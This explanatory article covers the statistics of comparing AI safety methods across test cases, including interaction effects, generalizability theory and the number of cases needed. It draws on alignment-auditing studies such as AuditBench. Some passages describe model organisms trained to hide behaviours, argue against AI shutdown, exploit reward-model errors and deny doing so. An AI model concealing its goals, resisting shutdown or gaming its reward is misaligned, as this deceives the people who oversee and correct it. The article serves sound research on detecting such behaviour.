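# Variance across test cases versus methods in AI safety evaluation

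## Methods, test cases and three sources of variation

AI safety researchers often compare several techniques by trying each one on several test problems. The techniques may be tools for finding hidden behaviour in a language model, lie detectors, ways of steering a model's answers, or defences against misuse. The scores differ partly because some techniques are better than others, partly because some problems are easier than others, and partly because some techniques suit particular problems. Analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher set out in the 1920s, separates these sources. Separating them matters because two experiments can give the same pair of techniques the same average scores, but only one may justify calling the first technique better.

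Most safety evaluations are meant to answer the question that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, phrases as "How safe is a given AI model?" Researchers comparing techniques instead use models only to test the techniques and learn which one to rely on.

### The table of methods by cases

A *method* is the safety technique being compared. A *test case* is one thing researchers try it on: a dataset, a benchmark, a scenario, or a model with a known flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has examples of both from alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in a model. One of its methods is prefilling, a tool that lets an investigating AI agent write the first words of the target model's reply, which the model then continues. One of its test cases is a model that the researchers trained to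 show a bias against AI regulation and not to admit it when asked.

A *run* is one repetition of a method on a case. In this example, the agent questions the target model and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second language model checks whether any guess is right. The researchers do 16 runs for each tool on each target, and the score is the share of runs that succeed.

The natural layout for such scores is a table with a row for each method and a column for each case. Each *cell* holds the result of one method on one case, averaged over the runs. If the researchers try every method on every case, the design is *crossed*.

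### Main effects, interaction and noise

The *main effect* of a method is its average over all the cases minus the overall average of the table. A method that averages 55% in a table with an overall average of 50% has a main effect of +5 points. The main effect of a case is the average of its column minus the overall average. In the same table, an easy case on which the methods average 85% has a main effect of +35 points.

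If there were only main effects, each cell would equal the overall average plus the two main effects. The method at +5 would score 50 + 5 + 35 = 90 on the case at +35. Suppose it scores 100 instead. The extra 10 points are the *interaction*, the part of a cell that remains after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. A positive interaction means that the method does better on the case than expected from the method's general quality and the case's general difficulty.

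*Noise* is the variation between runs of the same method on the same case. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent may find a hidden behaviour on Monday's run and miss it on Tuesday's with nothing else changed. The score of a single run is then

*y* = overall mean + method + case + interaction + noise.

Running a method more times on a test case reduces the noise in its average result but doesn't change the interaction between method and case. If the method's true success rate on the case is 50%, the average has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points with 16 runs and 2.5 points with 400. A 10-point interaction would be hard to see with 16 runs but clear with 400.

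With one run per cell, evaluators cannot distinguish an interaction between method and test case from noise, because either could account for what the main effects leave unexplained. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of the branch of measurement theory that deals with several sources of error at once, therefore combine interaction and error into a single term when there is one observation per cell. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks on which one language model grades the answers of others, and collected three gradings of each answer to separate noise from interaction. Repeated gradings can do this only if each comes from a separate run. The first attempt failed because the service that relayed the requests stored its responses and sent them out again, so 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical to the last byte and the noise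 appeared to be zero.

### Two invented tables

The following success rates, in per cent, are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each cell averages enough runs to make the noise negligible.

Table 1

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 55 |
| Method B | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Case mean | 85 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
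| A minus B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Table 2

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| Method B | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Case mean | 85 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A minus B | 30 | −10 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

Both tables have the same method averages and the same case averages, so a reader who saw only these averages could not tell which experiment had taken place.

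A source's contribution is measured by squaring its part of each cell and adding the squares over all eight cells, which gives its sum of squares. The case effects are +35, +15, −15 and −35. Their squares add up to 2,900, and since each effect appears in two rows, the sum of squares for cases is 5,800. The method effects are +5 and −5, each in four cells, so the sum for methods is 8 × 25 = 200. In Table 1 the scores predicted from the main effects match every cell exactly, so the sum for the interaction is 0. In Table 2 every cell differs from its predicted score by 10 points (Method A on Case 1 scores 100 instead of 90), so the sum for the interaction is 8 × 100 = 800.

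| Source | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,800 (97%) | 5,800 (85%) |
| Methods | 200 (3%) | 200 (3%) |
| Interaction | 0 (0%) | 800 (12%) |
| Total | 6,000 | 6,800 |

In Table 1, test cases account for 97% of the variance and methods for only 3%. The choice of method still matters, and the comparison is still meaningful, because A beats B by 10 points on every case. In Table 2, cases account for a smaller share, 85%, but the ranking is much less secure because A wins on two cases and loses on the other two.

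### Why difficult cases do not spoil a ranking

Anyone who compares two methods looks at the difference between their scores on the same case. Both scores contain the same overall mean and the same case effect, so subtraction removes them:

When methods A and B are tested on the same case, A's score minus B's score is the sum of three differences, each taken as A minus B. The first is the difference between the methods' overall effects, the second is the difference between their interactions with that case, and the third is the difference in noise.

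The case effect does not appear on the right-hand side, however large it is. For example, if the cases in Table 1 were almost equally hard, A might score 57, 56, 54 and 53, and B 47, 46, 44 and 43. The sum of squares for cases would drop from 5,800 to 20, and their share of the total from 97% to 9%. A would still beat B by 10 points on every case, so the evidence on A and B would be unchanged.

The interaction stays in the difference between the two methods' scores. In Table 2, the main effects differ by 10 points in A's favour, and the interaction adds 20 points to A's lead on two cases and subtracts 20 on the other two. A therefore leads by 30 points on the first two cases and trails by 10 on the others. In general, the order of two methods reverses when, on some case, the interaction favours the weaker method by more than the gap between the main effects. A smaller interaction makes the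 lead uneven without reversing it. If A led by 18, 18, 2 and 2 points, for example, it would still be the better choice on all four cases.

An uneven lead also depends on the scale, unlike a reversal. Table 1 has no interaction in percentage points, but an analyst comparing failure ratios would report one, because A fails half as often as B on Case 1 (10% against 20%) and only about a tenth less often on Case 4 (80% against 90%). The reversals in Table 2 remain on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, since 60 is still below 70.

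Researchers in educational testing reached the same conclusion decades ago, with pupils in place of methods and exam papers in place of cases. Shavelson and Webb observe that the difficulty of a test form is constant for everyone who takes it and so does not affect their rank order. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the interaction between persons and essay prompts as the extent to which the ordering of persons changes from prompt to prompt. He also distinguishes relative decisions, such as who writes better, from absolute ones, such as whether a person writes well enough. The difficulty of the prompts contributes to the error only in absolute decisions, because an easy set of prompts raises everyone's score. Likewise, a claim that one safety technique, A, finds more hidden behaviours than another, B, can hold even when the cases are very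 mixed, whereas a claim that A finds 55% of hidden behaviours depends directly on how hard the cases were.

Shavelson and Webb describe a study of disaster survivors that measured a damaging interaction. Two interviewers each spoke with the same 20 survivors, and two raters then scored the survivors' anxiety. The interviewers differed modestly in their general severity, with a variance of 0.49. The interaction between survivor and interviewer had a variance of 1.82, almost as large as the 1.84 for real differences between survivors. The order of the survivors therefore depended a good deal on who interviewed them, which would not have happened if one interviewer had simply drawn out more anxiety from everyone.

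Anand found a similar pattern in language-model benchmarks. With a panel of nine judges, differences between 42 systems made up only 4.1 to 4.5% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two sets of open-ended questions. That share alone is not enough to tell whether the benchmarks can rank the systems, because Anand's formula for the error of a comparison leaves out the difficulty of the questions. The formula does include the interactions of systems with questions and with judges. When a single judge scores every answer, adding questions cannot remove the error from the interaction between the systems and that judge.

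It matters which interaction is large. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), reports that the interaction between models and wrappers (the prompts placed around each test item) was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between models and items. Adding wrappers would therefore have improved the comparison much more than adding items, which would barely have helped.

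### What the crossed design protects against

This assumes that the methods are tested on the same cases. Suppose that, with the values in Table 1, one team tests B on Cases 1 and 2 and another tests A on Cases 3 and 4. B averages 70% and A averages 30%, so the worse method appears to lead by 40 points. The case effects no longer cancel, and the gap mostly reflects the difference between the cases. This is a risk whenever a reader compares two papers that use different test sets.

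Industrial experimenters deal with the same hazard by *blocking*. *Randomized block designs*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes engineers at a factory who want to compare four dosages of an implant in silicon wafers. No two furnace runs are alike, and each has room for only a few experimental wafers, so the engineers put one wafer of each dosage into every run and compare the dosages within runs. The furnace run corresponds to the test case. It is a large source of variation that doesn't interest the engineers and that they can remove through the design of the experiment.

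Another page of the handbook, NIST's *Multi-factor Analysis of Variance*, analyses 480 real measurements of ceramic strength. The batch of material accounted for 27% of the total sum of squares and the speed of the machine's table for 1%. The effect of table speed was still statistically significant at the 5% level, because the experimenters measured both speeds equally often in both batches. The model has no interaction terms, so any difference in the effect of speed between batches is counted in the residual, along with the noise. An analysis of safety methods that includes only main effects likewise can't show whether some methods work better on particular test cases.

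### Few cases, home-made, for failures nobody has seen

Reversals like those in Table 2 occur in safety work. In *AuditBench*, agents with access to transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, identified one hidden behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without the transcripts. For another behaviour, agents with the transcripts succeeded in 37 runs and agents without them in 60. Both gaps are far too large to be noise between runs.

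Safety researchers have few test cases, which makes it hard to average such reversals away. Sheshadri and colleagues note that earlier work on auditing agents offered only a handful of target models. Small sets remain common. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) relies on five flawed models, each with a well-behaved control. With so few cases, the choice of cases can determine which method scores higher. Replacing Case 3 in Table 2 with another case on which B leads by 10 would make the two methods tie. Replacing Case 1 in the same way as well would put B ahead by 10 points. In Table 1, A would stay ahead after any such replacement, as long as the new cases behaved like the old ones. Statistical theory has tools for inferring from a sample of cases whether new ones would do so.

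The researchers have usually built the cases themselves, too. The five flawed models just mentioned are *model organisms*, language models that researchers deliberately train to have a known undesirable behaviour. One recommends instant gratification over a clearly better long-term option, another argues against the shutdown of AI systems, and a third stops partway through a list of tasks. The name comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compared the work to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it. He described model organisms as test cases for efforts to show that an advanced AI system is safe.

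Researchers build flaws on purpose because natural examples are missing. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 essay in which Anthropic researchers made the case for this kind of work, starts from the lack of strong empirical evidence for the failures that worry them most, such as an AI system that deceives the people who train it. Constructed failures are useful for comparing methods because the researchers know what there is to find and can count hits and misses. The essay also acknowledges that heavy steering in training makes a failure easy to produce but proves little more than that the failure is possible. A failure that arises despite the developers' efforts to prevent it is much better evidence, but it is much harder to obtain. One reader replied that experiments with any such "spoonfeeding" are not very informative about what a model would do without it.

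That objection concerns how likely models are to go wrong. The worry for a ranking of methods is narrower. If artificial flaws are easier to find than natural ones by the same margin for every method (a main effect), the success rates are too high but the ranking holds. If they are easier only for certain methods (an interaction), the ranking may be wrong for natural flaws, which are the ones people need it for. There is some reason to suspect an interaction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which could make a planted flaw easier to detect than one that emerged diffusely. This would help a tool that reads those internals more than a tool that only asks questions. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

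## What statistical theory says about comparing methods on a sample of cases

### Fixed cases and random cases

Researchers who try methods A and B on the same test cases can conclude either that A did better on these cases or that A does better on cases of this kind, including untested ones. In statistical terms, the first conclusion treats the cases as *fixed*, and the second treats them as *random*, meaning a sample from a larger population.

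The same scores can answer the first question without answering the second. In Table 2, A's lead over B is 30, −10, 30 and −10 points. Its average lead over those four cases is 10 points, with no uncertainty because the noise is negligible. If the four cases are a sample, A's average lead in the population could differ substantially, and the usual 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −27 to 47 points.

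Sometimes the narrow conclusion, which covers only the tested cases, is enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a learner only has to know the answers on the list. The narrow conclusion can also be enough for a company that wants to remove one known flaw from one model. But researchers who compare auditing tools or lie detectors usually want to know which one to use on models that don't exist yet, so they have to treat their cases as a sample.

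### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The problem's best-known name comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists who studied language typically showed people two sets of words, averaged each person's responses over the words in each set, and tested whether the difference between the sets was consistent across people. That test treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed, so a significant result may not recur with other words.

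Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the fallacy with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The standard analysis supports only the first title, though most researchers would pick the second. In a random sample of 100 imaging experiments, Westfall and colleagues found 63 that used several stimuli and were clearly meant to generalise beyond them. They knew of no such experiment that had treated both people and stimuli as samples.

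Clark's remedy was to run the test once across people and once across words, then combine the two results into a conservative statistic called min F′. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked these tests by simulation. In extreme cases, testing only across people or only across words produced false positives at at least ten times the intended rate. When the words differed little from each other, min F′ was so conservative that it would miss real effects.

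Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise a critical reply to Clark by the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues. They argued that the bias comes from differences in the average difficulty of the words in each condition, and that careful experimenters already remove most of it by matching the words or using the same words in both conditions. They added that Clark's test assumes experimenters draw their words at random, which they do not always do.

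The first of these arguments applies only partly to safety methods. A crossed design already removes differences in difficulty, but neither it nor matching removes the interaction between methods and cases. If method A happens to suit the chosen cases, it will look better than it is, however well the design balances difficulty.

The second argument is more troubling in safety research, where researchers build most of the cases by hand. A statistical inference to "other cases" then covers only cases that similar researchers would build in a similar way. Extending it to flaws that arise naturally in training requires an argument beyond standard errors.

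Social psychologists later took up the problem with photographs and other stimuli instead of words. Wells and Windschitl (1999) urged experimenters to use several instances of any category they wanted to draw conclusions about. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, replaced Clark's pair of tests with a *mixed model*, a single regression that estimates the effect of the experimental condition and the random variation between people and between stimuli. They applied it to well-known published data and showed that leaving out either source of variation substantially biases the analysis.

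In a comparison of safety methods, the condition corresponds to the method and the stimulus to the test case. Repeated runs act much like additional participants. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, modelling the stimuli as a sample reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The extra participants had reduced the estimated uncertainty in the standard analysis but provided no information about other stimuli.

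### The variance of an average difference

The formula for the error of a comparison shows why. Suppose that researchers run methods A and B *r* times each on every one of *k* cases. Let *D* be A's average score minus B's on a single case. As before, the subtraction removes the case effect. It leaves the difference between the method effects, which the researchers want to estimate, plus two errors, one from the interactions and one from the noise.

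Let *I* be the variance of the interaction between methods and cases, and let *R* be the variance of a single run. If the interactions of A and B are independent, their difference has a variance of 2*I*, because the variances of independent quantities add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. The average of *r* runs has a variance of *R*/*r*, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2*R*/*r*. Averaging *D* over *k* independent cases divides everything by *k*:

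variance of the average difference = (2*I* + 2*R*/*r*) / *k*

The square root of this is the standard error. The variance between easy and hard cases appears nowhere in it.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the corresponding formulas for psychological experiments. It codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, so each stimulus has one interaction term, which raises the score in one condition and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Its formula has a 4 where the one above has a 2, but its interaction variance is half as large, so the result is the same. Analysts can avoid choosing between the two codings by calculating the variance of *D* directly from the differences on each case.

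More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose that A's true lead varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, so 2*I* is 400, and that each run either succeeds or fails, with a success rate near 50%, so *R* is about 2,500. These values give the following standard errors.

| Cases | Runs per case | Runs per method in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 224 | 7.1 |
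| 14 | 64 | 896 | 5.8 |
| 14 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.3 |
| 56 | 4 | 224 | 5.4 |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 3.6 |

Four times as many runs on the same 14 cases reduce the error from 7.1 to 5.8, and no number of runs can bring it below 5.3. Using four times as many cases, with the same number of runs on each, halves the original error of 7.1. Spreading the original 224 runs over 56 cases reduces the error almost as much as unlimited runs on 14 cases would.

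The last comparison holds generally. For a fixed total number of runs, the noise term is the same however researchers distribute them, while the interaction term falls with every new case. Researchers therefore get the most precise average by running as many cases as possible once each, although they then can't tell interaction from noise. Judd and colleagues make the same recommendation for experiments in which 30 people each judge 15 stimuli. Such an experiment samples 15 stimuli if everyone judges the same set, but 450 if everyone gets a different set. They concede that finding 450 suitable stimuli may be impossible, which is also the usual difficulty with model organisms.

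Another way to reduce the error is to make the cases more alike. Researchers who study face perception often edit out facial hair and other peculiarities, and Judd and colleagues point out that the results then apply only to faces without them. Similarly, safety researchers who plant every flaw with the same training recipe get a smaller interaction between method and case, but their results apply to a narrower population of cases.

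### Fourteen cases and fifty-six

Suppose that A beats B by 10 points on average, the true lead again has a standard deviation of 20 points between cases, and there are enough runs to ignore the noise. With 14 cases, the standard error is 20/√14, or 5.3 points. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.16 standard errors, or about −1.5 to 21.5, which includes zero. The multiplier is larger than the 1.96 used for large samples because 14 cases give only a rough estimate of the spread. With 56 independent cases, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval is about 4.6 to 15.4.

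If the true average lead is 10 points, a study with 14 cases has only about a 40% chance of finding it statistically significant, even with unlimited runs. With 56 cases the chance is about 95%. Judd and colleagues describe this limit for experiments in general and call it surprising, since many researchers assume that adding participants will eventually give them enough statistical power. They cite a meta-analysis in one area of psychology in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

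Testing more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often A wins, but does not make A win more often. If A's lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, zero lies half a standard deviation below the mean, so A wins on about 69% of new cases, whether the researchers tested 14 cases or 5,000. With the standard deviation held at 20, the 14-case interval for the mean lead corresponds to A winning on 47% to 86% of new cases, and the 56-case interval corresponds to 59% to 78%.

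The 56 cases have to be independent. Suppose researchers instead produce them by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four models. If A's lead depends only on the behaviour, testing four models with the same behaviour gives no more information than testing one, and the correct interval is the one for 14 cases. The same problem arises in reading-comprehension benchmarks, where several questions concern one passage. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises people who test language models to calculate standard errors by passage instead of by question. On popular benchmarks, the corrected standard errors could be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

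### Paired differences and noisy answers

Trying both methods on the same cases removes case effects from the standard error of the difference only if the analysis uses the pairing. In Table 1, A leads by 10 points on every case, so the standard error calculated from the four differences is zero. Calculating a separate standard error for each method and combining the two gives 22 points, because each separate error includes the variation between cases.

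Anthropic therefore recommends analysing the difference between two models' scores on each question, and reporting the mean difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. The higher the correlation, the smaller the standard error. Leading language models' scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks. If the two models' scores vary equally, this makes the standard error 16% to 45% smaller than in an unpaired analysis, with no extra testing. The reduction may be smaller for two safety methods that work in very different ways, because cases that are hard for one may be less likely to be hard for the other.

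Wang used millions of results from many pairs of models to measure how much of the remaining error comes from the questions and how much from the answers. *Data noise* is the error from having drawn these questions and not others, which in a paired comparison corresponds to the interaction term of the formula above. *Prediction noise* is the error from a model answering the same question differently each time, which corresponds to the run term.

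Wang found that when two models of similar accuracy *p* each answer every question once, the total variance of the difference between their scores on a question is predictably close to *p*(1 − *p*). Uncorrelated scores would give about twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, in the middle of Anthropic's range. Readers can also use the rule to judge a published result without the raw data. For two models that score around 50% on 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points.

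Wang's other main finding was that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. Wang also compared two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint, using a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, and averaging 36 answers per task would have cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

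This is consistent with the advice to collect more cases, because both follow from the same formula. Repeated runs help a great deal when run noise is large and the interaction is small, as it is between two nearly identical models on hundreds of questions. Wang attributes the pattern to developers training current models on similar data with similar methods. Safety methods can differ far more. In *AuditBench*, the Petri transcripts made agents much better at finding one behaviour and much worse at finding another, so the interaction there is large.

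Wang's results include an exception on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about program code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 (the temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words), but data noise dominated at 0.2. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so researchers would need to measure the ratios again before applying them to auditing or defences.

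The observed differences between methods vary across cases because of both interaction and leftover run noise, so an analyst who wants the interaction alone has to subtract the noise. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang's estimates were off by 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The standard error of the average difference needs no such correction, because it should include both kinds of variation.

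### Generalizability theory

The formulas so far concern two methods. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), covers the ranking of a whole group. If *M* is the variance between the methods' true averages, the generalizability coefficient for relative decisions is

*G* = *M* / (*M* + *I*/*k* + *R*/(*k* × *r*))

*G* is the share of the variance in the observed averages that comes from stable differences between the methods. The two error terms in the denominator add up to half the variance of the difference between two methods' averages, since the difference contains the errors of both. The theory includes case difficulty only for absolute decisions, by adding the variance between cases, divided by *k*, to the denominator.

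Suppose again that *I* is 200 and that run noise is negligible. *G* then depends on the number of cases and on how much the methods differ:

| Standard deviation between methods | 4 cases | 14 cases | 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 5 points | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how many cases they need. For a *G* of 0.8, they need 8 cases if the standard deviation between methods is 10 points, and 32 if it is 5 points. The two invented tables have the same method averages, but the estimated *G* is 1 in the table without the interaction and 0 in the table with it.

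A high *G* does not guarantee that the best methods are ranked correctly. Adding one useless method to the comparison increases *M* and therefore *G*, but does not help separate the two best methods. In the example with 14 cases and a *G* of 0.88, the standard error of a difference is 5.3 points, so two methods 3 points apart remain indistinguishable.

*G* also differs from the shares of the sum of squares in an ordinary analysis of variance, which describe only the observed data. Fleiss (1969), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Experimental Effects*, warned psychologists that in a complex design the proper measure of an effect's size depends on whether the other factors are fixed or random. A claim that methods account for 3% of the variance is therefore incomplete unless the analyst says which cases it covers.

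### Percentages, log-odds and reversals

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used for the scores. Many analysts prefer log-odds to percentages for success rates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 75% means odds of 3.

Suppose that method A always triples the odds of success compared with B. On three cases where B succeeds 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, A succeeds 25%, 75% and 96% of the time. A's advantage in log-odds is the same on all three cases, so there is no interaction. In percentage points the advantage is 15, 25 and 6, so an analysis of variance of the percentages will show an interaction. In Table 1, by contrast, A's lead is a constant 10 points, but in log-odds it is almost twice as large on the easiest and hardest cases (0.81) as on the two in between (0.44).

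Floors and ceilings produce the same effect in a cruder form. If a hidden behaviour is so obscure that neither tool ever finds it, both score 0%, and if it is so obvious that both always find it, both score 100%. A tool that leads by 20 points on moderately hard cases will seem to lose its advantage on these cases, although their scores contain no information about which tool is better. A different scoring rule could reveal the difference. For example, an agent allowed three guesses instead of ten might no longer score 100%.

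In a true reversal, one method does better on some cases and worse on others. The reversal remains on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, but which method has the higher average can depend on the scale. Suppose A succeeds 99% of the time on one case and 40% on another, while B succeeds 90% and 55% of the time. B has the higher average in percentages, by 72.5 to 69.5, but A has the higher average in log-odds, by 2.1 to 1.2, because the gap between 90% and 99% is much larger on that scale than the gap between 40% and 55%. If A does better on every case, it has the higher average on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

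All this applies to true success rates, but an observed reversal may be noise. With 16 runs per cell and success rates near 50%, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 18 points, so a 10-point lead for B over A on one case is weak evidence that B is really better there.

### Hierarchical models

Real evaluations are rarely as tidy as these tables, because questions are grouped into topics and topics into wider domains, and some cases have more runs than others. Researchers also work with little data, since a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars in model usage. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has released software for such data. *HiBayES* describes how the software fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate all the levels together instead of averaging the scores first and then applying a simple test.

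A hierarchical model treats each case's effect as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. It pulls the estimate for each case towards the overall average, more strongly when the case has few runs or when the cases seem similar. In the Bayesian version, the analyst starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data. The updated distributions give, for example, the probability that A's average lead exceeds 5 points.

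AISI tried the software on public benchmarks in three ways. With one language model and several benchmarks of unequal size, it didn't need to pad or discard data, as simpler tests can require. When comparing two language models, it found differences similar to those from ordinary *t*-tests but gave more detail about their uncertainty. The last trial used GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, where some tasks were always solved and others never. Log-odds are infinite at success rates of 0% and 100%, so a naive analysis on that scale fails for these tasks, but the hierarchical model could handle them together with the rest.

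The similar results for two models suggest that hierarchical models mainly give a fuller account of the uncertainty when the comparison is simple and balanced. They offer more when the data are uneven or have many levels.

Mixed models also need the right terms. Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily (2011) showed with simulations that a common kind of mixed model can produce "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives. Such a model gives each participant and each item its own average but assumes that the condition affects them all equally. A model of safety methods that includes the difficulty of each case but leaves out the interaction between method and case would have the same flaw.

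The software can't make up for having too few cases either. With only three or four, the data contain very little information about how much A's lead varies, so the width of the final interval depends heavily on the prior the analyst chose.

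## Experiments that cross auditing tools with deliberately flawed models

### One model and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment with a single test case. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four teams of researchers tried to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during its training. Marks's group invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot that reward models really make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never admit why. The chatbot also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested a general aim of pleasing reward models.

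Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the training data, so that access looks like the most valuable tool. But the teams audited only one model. Each team's result combines the general quality of its tools, how well they suit this model, and the team's own skill and luck, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

Another reason to suspect an interaction was that a very small part of the training data explained the whole flaw, so a team that found that part could read off the list of errors. Anthropic points out that real flaws may not be explained in the training data this way, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

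The evidence on individual tools also came from this one case. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same query turned up the key documents equally well. When the query was a recipe with misplaced chocolate, that search should find only more recipes, whereas the autoencoder found features about reward-model errors. Even within one model, the autoencoder's advantage depended on the query.

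Human teams cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having AI agents audit the same model, as many times as the budget permits. Repeated runs on one model show how much the results vary by chance, but not whether a tool would work on another model.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues took copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, a model with the behaviour called Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

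They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. *Transcript distillation* uses 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour and the evaluations that revealed it.

Models trained in either way sometimes confess when asked. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document models on 51%. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. In both, an automated questioner first extracts confessions, and a language model then rewrites the replies to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the target on the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and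 produces models that confess less.

The design has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment. Pairing each model with each of 13 sets of tools gives 728 combinations, and 16 runs of each make 11,648 runs.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every set it can chat with the target and set its instructions, and in the default set it can do nothing else. The other twelve sets add one tool each:

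- Four *black-box* tools need no access to the model's internals. They are prefilling, user sampling (the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply), text completion (the target continues raw text outside any chat), and a set of transcripts from the auditing program Petri.
- Three *scaffolded* tools are versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.
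- Five *white-box* tools use the internals. Sparse autoencoders are one. The logit lens shows which words the model is leaning towards partway through its computation, and activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Two steering tools push that activity in a chosen direction, one towards honesty and the other towards the state that a confession-seeking prefill produces.

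The agent finalises its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks them, with instructions to reject vague or general observations. The agent is told from the start that there is a planted behaviour to find, and wrong guesses carry no penalty as long as one of the ten is right. The scores therefore measure how often a tool helps to find a flaw that is certainly there. They don't measure false alarms on models without a flaw.

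### Large differences between tools and between models

Averaged over all 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues report these success rates:

| Tools | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Default agent | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling and text completion without scaffold | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
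| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The best tool's rate is 36 percentage points higher than the worst tool's. Each rate is based on 896 runs, so the difference between two tools has a standard error of at most 2.4 points from run noise alone. The three plain black-box tools are therefore indistinguishable from the default agent, while their scaffolded versions score far higher than it does.

The models differ almost as much. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeds in 51.3% of runs on document models with SFT concealment and in 22.2% on transcript models with KTO concealment. This difference in difficulty cancels out in comparisons between tools, but how much the tools help also differs between the two groups.

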